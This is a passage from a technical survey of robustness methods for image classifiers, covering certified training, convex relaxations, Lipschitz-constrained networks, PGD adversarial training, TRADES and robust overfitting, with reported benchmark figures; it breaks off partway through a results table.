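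α,β-CROWN is a widely used verifier of this kind. It obtains its bounds from CROWN's backward pass and improves them with gradient steps. The α in its name refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which Wong and Kolter had fixed and which this verifier adjusts for each subproblem. The β refers to multipliers that bring the condition of each split, such as "the input of this ReLU is at least zero", into the bound. These are again points of a dual problem, so every intermediate value is valid and the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is positive. Because the bounds need only passes through the network, a graphics processor can handle many branches at once.

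Running time depends heavily on the network. Gowal and colleagues used a different complete method, a mixed-integer solver with a binary variable for each ambiguous ReLU, and allowed it ten minutes per image. Few of the 10,000 MNIST test images reached that limit; if all had, one machine would have needed 69 days. For a small network trained with Wong and Kolter's method at ε = 0.3, the solver ran out of time on 58 images. Gowal and colleagues counted an image as not robust when neither the solver nor a linear program finished, so time limits can lower a certified accuracy but never raise it.

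For networks trained only or almost only on IBP bounds, a complete solver may certify few images beyond those that intervals already certify. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it added only half a percentage point, but at 2/255 it certified 50.0% of images instead of 44.1%. Networks trained on attacks are much harder to verify, and for several of them the solver proved nothing useful within the limit. Networks trained with mixed losses are somewhat harder to verify than those trained with IBP, so their results depend more on the solver's search. A complete solver was too slow for the largest network in Gowal and colleagues' study, an ImageNet model with 1.8 million hidden units, so they reported only what intervals could prove.

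Verifiers have improved a good deal since then, but Kaulen and colleagues still found that complete verification took too much computation to run for every configuration they tried. They chose settings using an incomplete bound that takes less computation, and saved the complete verifier for the final measurement.

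## Why looser relaxations often train better networks

A tighter relaxation usually certifies more images on a given network, but training with it often doesn't produce a better network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations, then certified each trained network at ε = 0.3 using the relaxation it was trained with. They measured tightness separately, on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε.

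| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for ambiguous ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP's bound, without mixing in IBP's | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The ranking by accuracy is almost the reverse of the ranking by tightness. IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, and lost the sixth by 0.7 percentage points.

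hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. With a perfect optimizer, training with hBox would therefore do at least as well as training with IBP. It did worse by 3 points on the convolutional network and by 17 on a fully connected one, because gradient descent did not find the better weights that existed.

### The convex relaxation barrier

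Before this explanation was available, the natural plan was to tighten the relaxations. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured the limits of that plan. Their framework covers every method that relaxes each activation separately, including IBP, CROWN, and Wong and Kolter's dual. For ReLU networks, the tightest such method is a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every ambiguous unit and takes each hidden unit's limits l and u from exact linear programs. They proved that the dual problem has the same optimum, so solving it instead cannot give a tighter bound.

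Computing this optimum requires solving two linear programs per hidden unit for every image. Salman and colleagues did this on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, using more than 22 CPU-years. They tested fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, trained normally, on PGD attacks, or with Wong and Kolter's bound.

An exact solver with a one-hour limit placed the robust error of an MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained on PGD attacks at ε = 0.1, between 16.3% and 34.4%. The best layer-wise relaxation could only prove that the error was at most 61.6%, compared with 71.3% for Wong and Kolter's fast method. When the same architecture was trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, the true robust error was 14.5%, and the two methods proved upper bounds of 17.2% and 18.3%, respectively. The best relaxation took years of computation and improved modestly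 on the fast method in both cases, but its bound for the attack-trained network was still far above the solver's range.

They also searched for the smallest harmful perturbation for each of ten images per dataset. On the MNIST networks trained normally or on attacks, the smallest perturbation PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius the relaxations could certify. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times as large.

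The barrier applies to methods that treat a ReLU as a function of a single number, the weighted sum of its inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it by relaxing each ReLU as a function of all its inputs. In the earlier example, the maximum of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1 is 2, but the triangle relaxation gives 3. Since x₁ is at most 1, the first ReLU is at most 1 + x₂ and the second is at most 1 − x₂, and these bounds add up to 2. The triangle relaxation can't use them because it bounds each ReLU using only x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, not the separate inputs. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm built on such inequalities verified more than the best possible method subject to the barrier.

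Multi-neuron relaxations instead constrain several units jointly, for instance by requiring that the two outputs above add up to at most 2. Jovanović and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for training.

Salman and colleagues noted that their barrier need not limit training, because training can produce networks on which even loose bounds are accurate, as IBP training does. They still expected tighter estimates to give better results in all cases, but this turned out to be wrong for training.

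### Discontinuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues traced the optimizer's failures to two properties of the bounds. One is discontinuity, meaning that a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump. CROWN, for example, uses z = 0 as the lower line for an ambiguous ReLU if its input range extends at least as far below zero as above, and z = a otherwise.

In a variant of their example, the margin is 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For every w from −1 to 1, the smallest margin is 1, and IBP gives this value exactly. CROWN also gives 1 while w is zero or negative. Just above zero, CROWN uses a different line to bound the ReLU, and its bound on the margin drops to w, which is almost 0. At w = 0.1, the gradient of the bound points towards larger w, so an optimizer that has stepped past zero gets no signal to return to the much better values just below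 it.

hBox has a similar jump at the point where an ambiguous ReLU becomes always active, since it then switches from an interval to the exact line z = a. Wong and Kolter's relaxation has none, because its two lines merge into the exact function as l or u approaches zero. It suffers from the other defect, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. The slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the weights, and every layer passes such ratios on to the next. If the first-layer weights move a distance t along a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in t. Wong and Kolter's are ratios of polynomials in t, and with two hidden layers of 100 units the degree can be as high as 60,000. Functions like this can have many poor local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

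All four tighter relaxations in the table have at least one of these defects and IBP has neither, but five relaxations are few to generalize from. A controlled experiment on MNIST by Jovanović and colleagues gives better evidence. They loosened IBP by widening every interval by ω on both sides before each ReLU. Certified accuracy fell from 85.4% at ω = 0.01 to 73.4% at ω = 2, so tightness does help when nothing else changes. They then widened the intervals by an amount that never exceeded ω but jumped repeatedly as the bounds moved. With very frequent jumps and ω = 2, accuracy was only 11.3%, about what always guessing the same digit would achieve, even though these intervals were tighter than those widened by the full ω. With only a few jumps, accuracy was 78.3%, higher than the 73.4% from constant widening. A small amount of discontinuity can thus be worth accepting for a tighter bound.

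Jovanović and colleagues tried many modifications to repair the tight relaxations, but most of those that fixed one property damaged another. For example, always using z = a for CROWN's ambiguous ReLUs removed the jumps caused by switching lines but introduced new ones elsewhere. A further change made the bound continuous but much looser. None of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

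If the obstacle is the shape of the loss, changing the optimizer should help even when the relaxation stays the same. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replaced the loss at each setting of the weights with its average when Gaussian noise is added to those weights. They proved that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable even where the original jumps. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes the slope of CROWN's bound at w = 0.1 from +1 to about −0.2, so gradient steps lead back over the edge to the region where the bound is 1. The noise has to be large enough to remove the bad optima without also flattening the good ones.

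The average cannot be computed exactly, so one of their two methods, PGPE, estimates its gradient from the losses at 256 randomly shifted copies of the weights. The table shows certified accuracy for a small three-layer network, which a complete verifier checked in every case.

| Test set and ε | IBP | CROWN | CROWN with PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
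| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 22.2% |

At the two smaller budgets, smoothing put the tight relaxation ahead. PGPE is a crude optimizer, and IBP did worse with it than with ordinary gradients. When both relaxations used PGPE, CROWN beat IBP on all four tests. This is good evidence that optimization causes much of the paradox. The last row is harder to explain this way, because smoothing did not help CROWN at 8/255 and plain IBP stayed well ahead. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large budgets need the stronger regularization that loose bounds impose, but leave open whether the known defects account for the whole paradox.

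Their other method, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at just two shifted copies of the weights, so it only doubles the computation needed for training. On a five-layer network with 1.25 million parameters, CROWN with RGS reached 72.6% clean and 59.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 70.6% and 56.4% for MTL-IBP. On a smaller version of this network, CROWN reached 53.2% certified accuracy even without smoothing, compared with 45.4% for IBP, so the paradox does not hold everywhere. However, MTL-IBP reached 63.2% certified accuracy with a seven-layer network of 17 million parameters, and CROWN's bounds required too much computation to use on a network of that size.

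### What intervals cannot prove

IBP may also have limits that no optimizer can remove. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found one with three data points. The points lie on a line at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle point in one class and the outer two in the other. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, has the right sign for every input less than 1 away from any of the points. But on the interval from −r to r, IBP's lower bound is 1 − 2r, which is positive only for r below 0.5. The triangle relaxation gives 1 − r and certifies every radius below 1.

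Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network, whatever its depth or layout, lets IBP certify these points at every radius below 1. Such a network would have to output 0 at both −1 and 1, where the class changes. They showed that if a network has the same output at both ends of an interval, IBP's range for some smaller interval strictly inside it also includes that output. Here the smaller interval lies within a radius below 1 of the middle point, so IBP cannot prove that the output stays positive there.

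For any one radius below 1, there is a network that IBP can certify. Jovanović and colleagues point out that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. However, the network may need more than one hidden layer. For points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, Mirman and colleagues proved that IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer at radius α once there are 2/α + 5 points, which is nine points at α = 0.5. A robust network with one hidden layer still exists for any number of points.

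These results probably explain little of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets, although Mirman and colleagues offer them as an explanation. The three-point theorem applies only when perturbation sets of different classes nearly touch. At a budget of 8/255, two images of different classes would have to differ by no more than about 16/255 in every pixel value, and photographs of different objects are rarely that similar. The theorem also doesn't show how large a certifiable network must be or how hard it is to find.

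### Tuning for the whole trade-off

Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method for its whole range of trade-offs, which helps separate the effect of better methods from the effect of better tuning. An earlier benchmark, CTBench by Mao and colleagues, retuned the main methods with up to 250 settings each, but only for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials per method on each benchmark, in three runs of 100, and used a statistical model of the earlier results to choose each new trial. They trained the same seven-layer network with every method, then used α,β-CROWN to certify the selected networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

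Kaulen and colleagues list two of the resulting networks for each method and benchmark. The table gives the clean and certified accuracy of the one with the higher certified accuracy. Tiny ImageNet contains 64 × 64 images in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
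| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

SABR has the highest clean accuracy listed on each benchmark: 82.0%, 56.1% and 42.1%, with certified accuracies of 64.1%, 34.3% and 27.4%.

The newer methods are clearly better at the small budgets. At 8/255, all four methods certify about the same share of images, and the oldest has the highest figure in the table. A 2021 version of IBP had already certified 35.0%, and the best published result that Kaulen and colleagues list is 35.4%, from the paper that introduced MTL-IBP. Certified accuracy at this budget has barely improved since 2021, though clean accuracy has risen somewhat.

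Old methods also improved a great deal with tuning. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy rose from the 67.6% reported in CTBench to 76.3% here, and its certified accuracy rose from 57.1% to 60.9%. Part of the gain came from gradually shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the verified one, a step that later papers had dropped as unnecessary.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the settings in the main experiments were tuned on the test images, as in most work in the field. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and the results were worse at every trade-off for 2/255 and at nearly every one for 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance on new images. Some of the drop may be due to the smaller training set, if the networks were not trained on the images set aside.

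### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 try to recover the clean accuracy that networks lose when trained with interval bounds. Both train a certifiable network, the student, using a teacher of the same architecture that was trained on attacked images. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the student to match the teacher's last hidden layer. The training loss widens each of the student's values on an attacked image into a range that extends part of the way to its interval bounds. It then penalizes the distance between the teacher's value on the clean image and the farther end of that range. De Palma reports better trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy than the best earlier methods, and students with much higher certified accuracy than their teachers. The teacher's own robustness was essential to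 these results.

AD-CERT, the method described earlier, matches class probabilities instead. Melis and colleagues proved that this gives the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. If the teacher rates a blurry image of a cat as 70% cat and 20% dog, training pushes the student toward those probabilities under attack rather than toward 100% cat.

### Tighter proofs after training

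A relaxation unsuitable for training can still help check the finished network. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, look for a compromise between fast linear relaxations and tight semidefinite ones. They keep the triangle for each ReLU and add variables for the products of selected pairs of units. For a pair with values a and b, the new variables p, q and s stand for a², b² and ab. They must satisfy s² ≤ pq, which the true products always do. This avoids a semidefinite relaxation's condition on the whole matrix of products, which is slow to enforce.

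Adding more pairs can only tighten the bound, so the user can choose how much time to spend. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method certified more images than linear programs and was competitive with α,β-CROWN. Maleki and colleagues also describe a procedure that applies slower verifiers only to the wrong classes that faster ones could not rule out. On a fully connected MNIST network, it matched the certified accuracy of the semidefinite method in up to 86% less time. These methods certify robustness that a network already has, without changing the network.

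### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

Another approach avoids relaxations and builds the network so that a simple bound is tight. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance its input moves. If the margin function has constant K and equals m at an image, no perturbation shorter than m/K can change the label. Certification then takes only one ordinary run of the network.

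Finding a good K is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid one, but it can be far too large, especially in a deep network, where the overestimates multiply. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

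Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input, avoid this problem. They preserve every Euclidean distance, so each of them, and any product of them, has Lipschitz constant 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network from such matrices. Between the matrices, the network takes the absolute value of some coordinates, which never increases a distance. The whole network so has constant 1, and the difference between two scores has a constant of at most √2. Certifying an image at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 therefore requires the correct score to exceed every other by 0.2.

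Hu and colleagues multiply each matrix by a small rotation at every step, because an ordinary gradient step would make the matrices slightly non-orthogonal. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation, so they use the first few terms of its series, which are accurate enough for small steps. The remaining errors accumulate, so once per pass through the data they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. They also proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign, so LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some channels.

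LipNeXt's certificates are for the ℓ2 norm, so its figures are not comparable with the ℓ∞ results above. At the same ℓ2 radius, it improves on most earlier networks of this type. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, without extra training data, a version with 256 million parameters reached 85.0% clean and 73.2% certified accuracy. The best earlier network, BRONet, reached 81.6% and 70.6% with 68 million parameters. At 108/255, an older design called AOL certified 49.0% of images, compared with LipNeXt's 43.3%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

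The gains from size are clearest on ImageNet, where earlier networks of this type had done poorly. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, LipNeXt with two billion parameters certified 22.4% of test images and had 41.0% clean accuracy, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt certified 41.2%. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, had certified 37.6% at that radius, and 40.7% when it also trained on artificially generated images.

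## Adversarial training: minimizing the loss found by an attack

At every step of adversarial training, an attack searches for damaging versions of the current images, and the trainer updates the weights on whatever the attack finds. Unlike certified methods, this provides no proof of robustness, but it needs only gradients, so it works on any network that can be trained normally. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, survey its use on convolutional, recurrent and graph networks, transformers and diffusion models, for tasks including malware detection and medical image segmentation. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, still describe it as the most widely used way to make networks robust.

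Adversarial training also keeps much more accuracy than certified training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy in Kaulen and colleagues' comparison had 51.0% clean and 35.4% certified accuracy. With plain adversarial training, Gonçalves and colleagues got 85.0% clean accuracy and 44.3% under AutoAttack from a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. The strongest network that Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) attacked in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* kept 70.7% under AutoAttack, though it was much larger and also trained on artificially generated images. Accuracies measured under attack are only upper bounds on true robust accuracy. The certified network's true robust accuracy is also at most 51.0%, because a network can't be robust on an image it already misclassifies.

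The basic method has survived years of attempts to break it. Mądry and colleagues released their networks in 2017, invited others to attack them, and reported 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists five other CIFAR-10 defences whose accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% under the attacks of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, at the same perturbation budget or a smaller one. Gonçalves and colleagues measured 44.3% with AutoAttack, which is close to the original figure, although the two networks differ.

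### The training loop

The standard attack in training is PGD. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and shift every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the perturbation set, or the valid range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value.
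5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the final images, and update the weights.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big)$$

where Π is the projection back to the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. If the random start shifts a red value of 120 to 123 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 125, then to 127, and then to 129, which the projection lowers to the limit of 128.

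The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because, as in the linear case, the size of a value's gradient does not affect how far an ℓ∞ attacker should move that value. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens any perturbation that exceeds the budget.

A random start can keep the attack from following a misleading slope. In the two-unit network of the first section, where δ may range from −0.1 to +0.1, an attack that starts at δ = 0 moves to −0.1 and misses the error at +0.1. Above δ = 0.04 the slope reverses, so an attack that starts there moves toward +0.1 and finds the error. A uniformly random start falls in this region 30% of the time, and the probability that twenty independent starts all miss it is below 0.1%. Mądry and colleagues used a single start per image during training because each pass through the data draws a new one.

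A real perturbation set has thousands of dimensions, and PGD could in principle miss the worst points almost every time. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images. The runs ended at many points, about as far apart as random points in the set, but the final losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

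The conjecture has held approximately. Gonçalves and colleagues' plain network had 49.1% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed an error on about one image in twenty. The difference can be larger for modified networks. When Gonçalves and colleagues added a module that rescales a network's internal activations, accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack.

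### Why the gradient at the worst point is the right one

Step 6 treats the attacked image as a fixed training example. But the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it moves when they change, and it is not obvious that the update may ignore this movement. Danskin's theorem shows when it may. Let

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

be the robust loss of one example over its perturbation set S. If the loss is smooth in the weights and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

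$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

The movement of δ* contributes nothing because δ* already maximizes the loss over the allowed set. If δ* lies inside the set, the loss is flat there to first order. If it lies on the boundary, the loss may still increase outside the set, but the attacker cannot move there.

This holds for the linear classifier from the first section, which had w = (1, −2, 0.5), x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), label +1, ε = 0.1 and worst margin w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁. The gradient of the worst margin with respect to w is x − ε·sign(w) = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1). The attacked image x + δ* is also (0.5, 0.3, 0.1). When that image is held fixed, the gradient of the margin w·(x + δ*) + b with respect to w is the image itself, so the two gradients are equal.

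When several perturbations tie for the maximum, the theorem gives only the slope of φ in each direction, which is the largest of the slopes for the tied perturbations. Mądry and colleagues add a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the robust loss. Their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises it, and the corollary is false in general. Suppose a linear classifier gives weight 0 to a feature whose value is 0. Shifting that feature by +0.1 or −0.1 doesn't change the margin, so the two shifts tie. If the attack returns +0.1, training makes the weight positive, say 0.2, because that raises the margin on the attacked image. The attacker can then switch to −0.1, which makes the worst margin 0.02 lower than before the update.

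Networks also break the smoothness condition, because a ReLU has a bend at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training practically never lands exactly on a bend. A more serious problem is that PGD may stop at a local maximum. The theorem then applies to a smaller set around that point, so an update lowers the loss there but may not lower it at a worse point elsewhere. In the two-unit network, training on δ = −0.1 raises a margin that was already positive and can leave the error at δ = +0.1 in place. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily throughout.

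### The first results

Mądry and colleagues showed how much the choice of training attack matters by training the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and testing each version at ε = 8/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full ε in a single step.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Under the one-step attack | Under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
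| One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, their PGD-trained network had 98.8% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, which was the lowest under any attack they tried.

Robust classification also needed larger networks. A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through the boxes around them, so a robust boundary has to be more complicated. The smallest MNIST networks learned to classify unaltered digits well, but gave the same answer for every image when Mądry and colleagues trained them on PGD attacks. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3% and accuracy under PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

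The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each compared single pixels with a threshold. If a pixel is darker than the threshold by more than ε, the attacker can't change the filter's output at that pixel. Mądry and colleagues tried building this and other features of the network into new ones by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled the new networks on every test image.

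### TRADES

PGD training applies the correct label only to attacked images, and offers no direct way to choose between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues derived a loss with such a control, called TRADES, by splitting robust error into two parts. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier answer with the sign of a score f(x). An example counts towards the robust error either because the classifier is wrong on x itself, or because it is right on x and some allowed x′ changes the answer. These cases cannot overlap, so

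$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

where R_nat is the error on unaltered inputs and R_bdy, the boundary error, is the share of correctly classified inputs that lie within reach of the decision boundary.

Neither part is differentiable, since both count errors. To bound them, take a decreasing function φ that is never negative and is at least 1 at zero, such as the hinge loss. An error on x means that f(x)y is at most 0, so φ(f(x)y) is at least 1. If x′ changes the answer, f(x)f(x′) is at most 0, and dividing it by a positive number λ does not change its sign. Therefore

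$$R_{\text{rob}}\le \mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\big(f(x)y\big)+\max_{x'}\varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Zhang and colleagues prove a sharper version, which bounds how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible error on unaltered inputs. They also show that no better bound of this form holds for every data distribution.

For several classes, the ordinary cross-entropy replaces the first term and a comparison of class probabilities replaces the second. In the form that appears in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), the loss is

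$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

where p_θ(x) contains the network's class probabilities, and β corresponds to 1/λ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The label appears only in the first term. The second penalizes any change in the network's answer, whether or not the answer is right, so trainers can also compute it on unlabelled images. The attack has to start slightly away from x, because the divergence has its minimum at x′ = x and its gradient is zero there. Zhang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

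The weight β sets how much clean accuracy to give up for a more stable answer. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a line and the correct label switches after every interval of length ε. A classifier that follows the labels has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is close enough to a switch for an attacker to change the answer. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error and a robust error of 50%. TRADES favours the first classifier as β approaches zero and the second as β grows without limit.

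Zhang and colleagues measured the same trade on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, at a budget of about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. It also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Most of its lead of nearly ten points under PGD turned out to come from something other than the new loss.

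### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a network usually keeps improving on test images even after it fits every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust test error starts to rise partway through. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured this error after every pass through the data. It dropped to 43.2% shortly after pass 100, when the schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

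| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust error on them during training, and kept the weights with the lowest error. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best weights from the whole run. None of the usual ways to limit overfitting did as well when training ran to the end. Penalties on large weights gave 53.0% and 55.2%, blending pairs of training images gave 49.1%, and blanking out a square of each image gave 48.8%. Larger networks had lower robust error throughout, but their error still rose late in training.

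Early stopping also explains the apparent lead of TRADES over plain PGD training. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% from weights saved before the end of training, but when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. When they stopped plain PGD training early, with the same architecture and attack, they got 42.3%. The 43.4% and 42.3% figures both come from weights selected on the test images, so both are slightly optimistic, but the comparison is fair. TRADES still lets users control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but its loss did not make networks much more robust than plain PGD training with early stopping.

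The cause of robust overfitting is less clear than the remedy. A network can fit every attacked training image and still do well on new ones. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that, for well-separated classes and suitable perturbation sizes, infinitely many large networks have almost no robust training error and low robust error on new data. Their proof constructs such networks but does not show that gradient descent finds them.

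Another remedy is to average the weights over the course of training. After each update, the trainer also updates a second set of weights,

$$\bar w\leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

and uses w̄ for the finished network. This exponential moving average changes slowly, so much of the random movement in individual updates cancels out. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, gives results from a benchmark in which every method keeps the weights with the best robustness on held-out images. Averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5%, so it added about six points to what early stopping alone achieved.

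### Different losses for the attacker and the trainer

Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the loss that the attacker maximizes. Minimizing cross-entropy is a sensible way to train for few errors, because a low enough cross-entropy guarantees a correct answer. But an attacker who maximizes it can raise the loss without causing an error. With ten classes, the answer is certainly right if the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, and certainly wrong if it is above log 10, about 2.30, but can be either in between. With two classes, both limits are log 2, so the objection applies only to problems with three or more classes.

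Robey and colleagues give an example in which the strongest possible cross-entropy attack fails to find an error that exists. A linear classifier gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the input (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The highest cross-entropy within this distance is 0.97, at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still correct. At (0.57, −0.43), which is also within reach, the scores are about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class. The cross-entropy there is only 0.92 because the second class has a low score. Maximizing cross-entropy favors raising the scores of all wrong classes together, while an error requires only one of them to exceed the correct class's score.

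The alternative from Robey and colleagues gives the attacker and the trainer separate objectives, which makes the problem a non-zero-sum game. For each wrong class, their attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), maximizes that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. The trainer minimizes cross-entropy on that perturbation. If the difference is positive, the classifier mislabels the perturbed input. If the maximization is exact and no difference is positive, no allowed perturbation causes an error. However, gradient steps can miss the maximum of a score difference, just as they can miss the maximum of cross-entropy.

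They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method and tested both the early-stopped weights and the final weights. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, early stopping | 10-step PGD, early stopping / end | APGD, early stopping / end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 46.7% / 39.9% | 44.4% / 42.6% |
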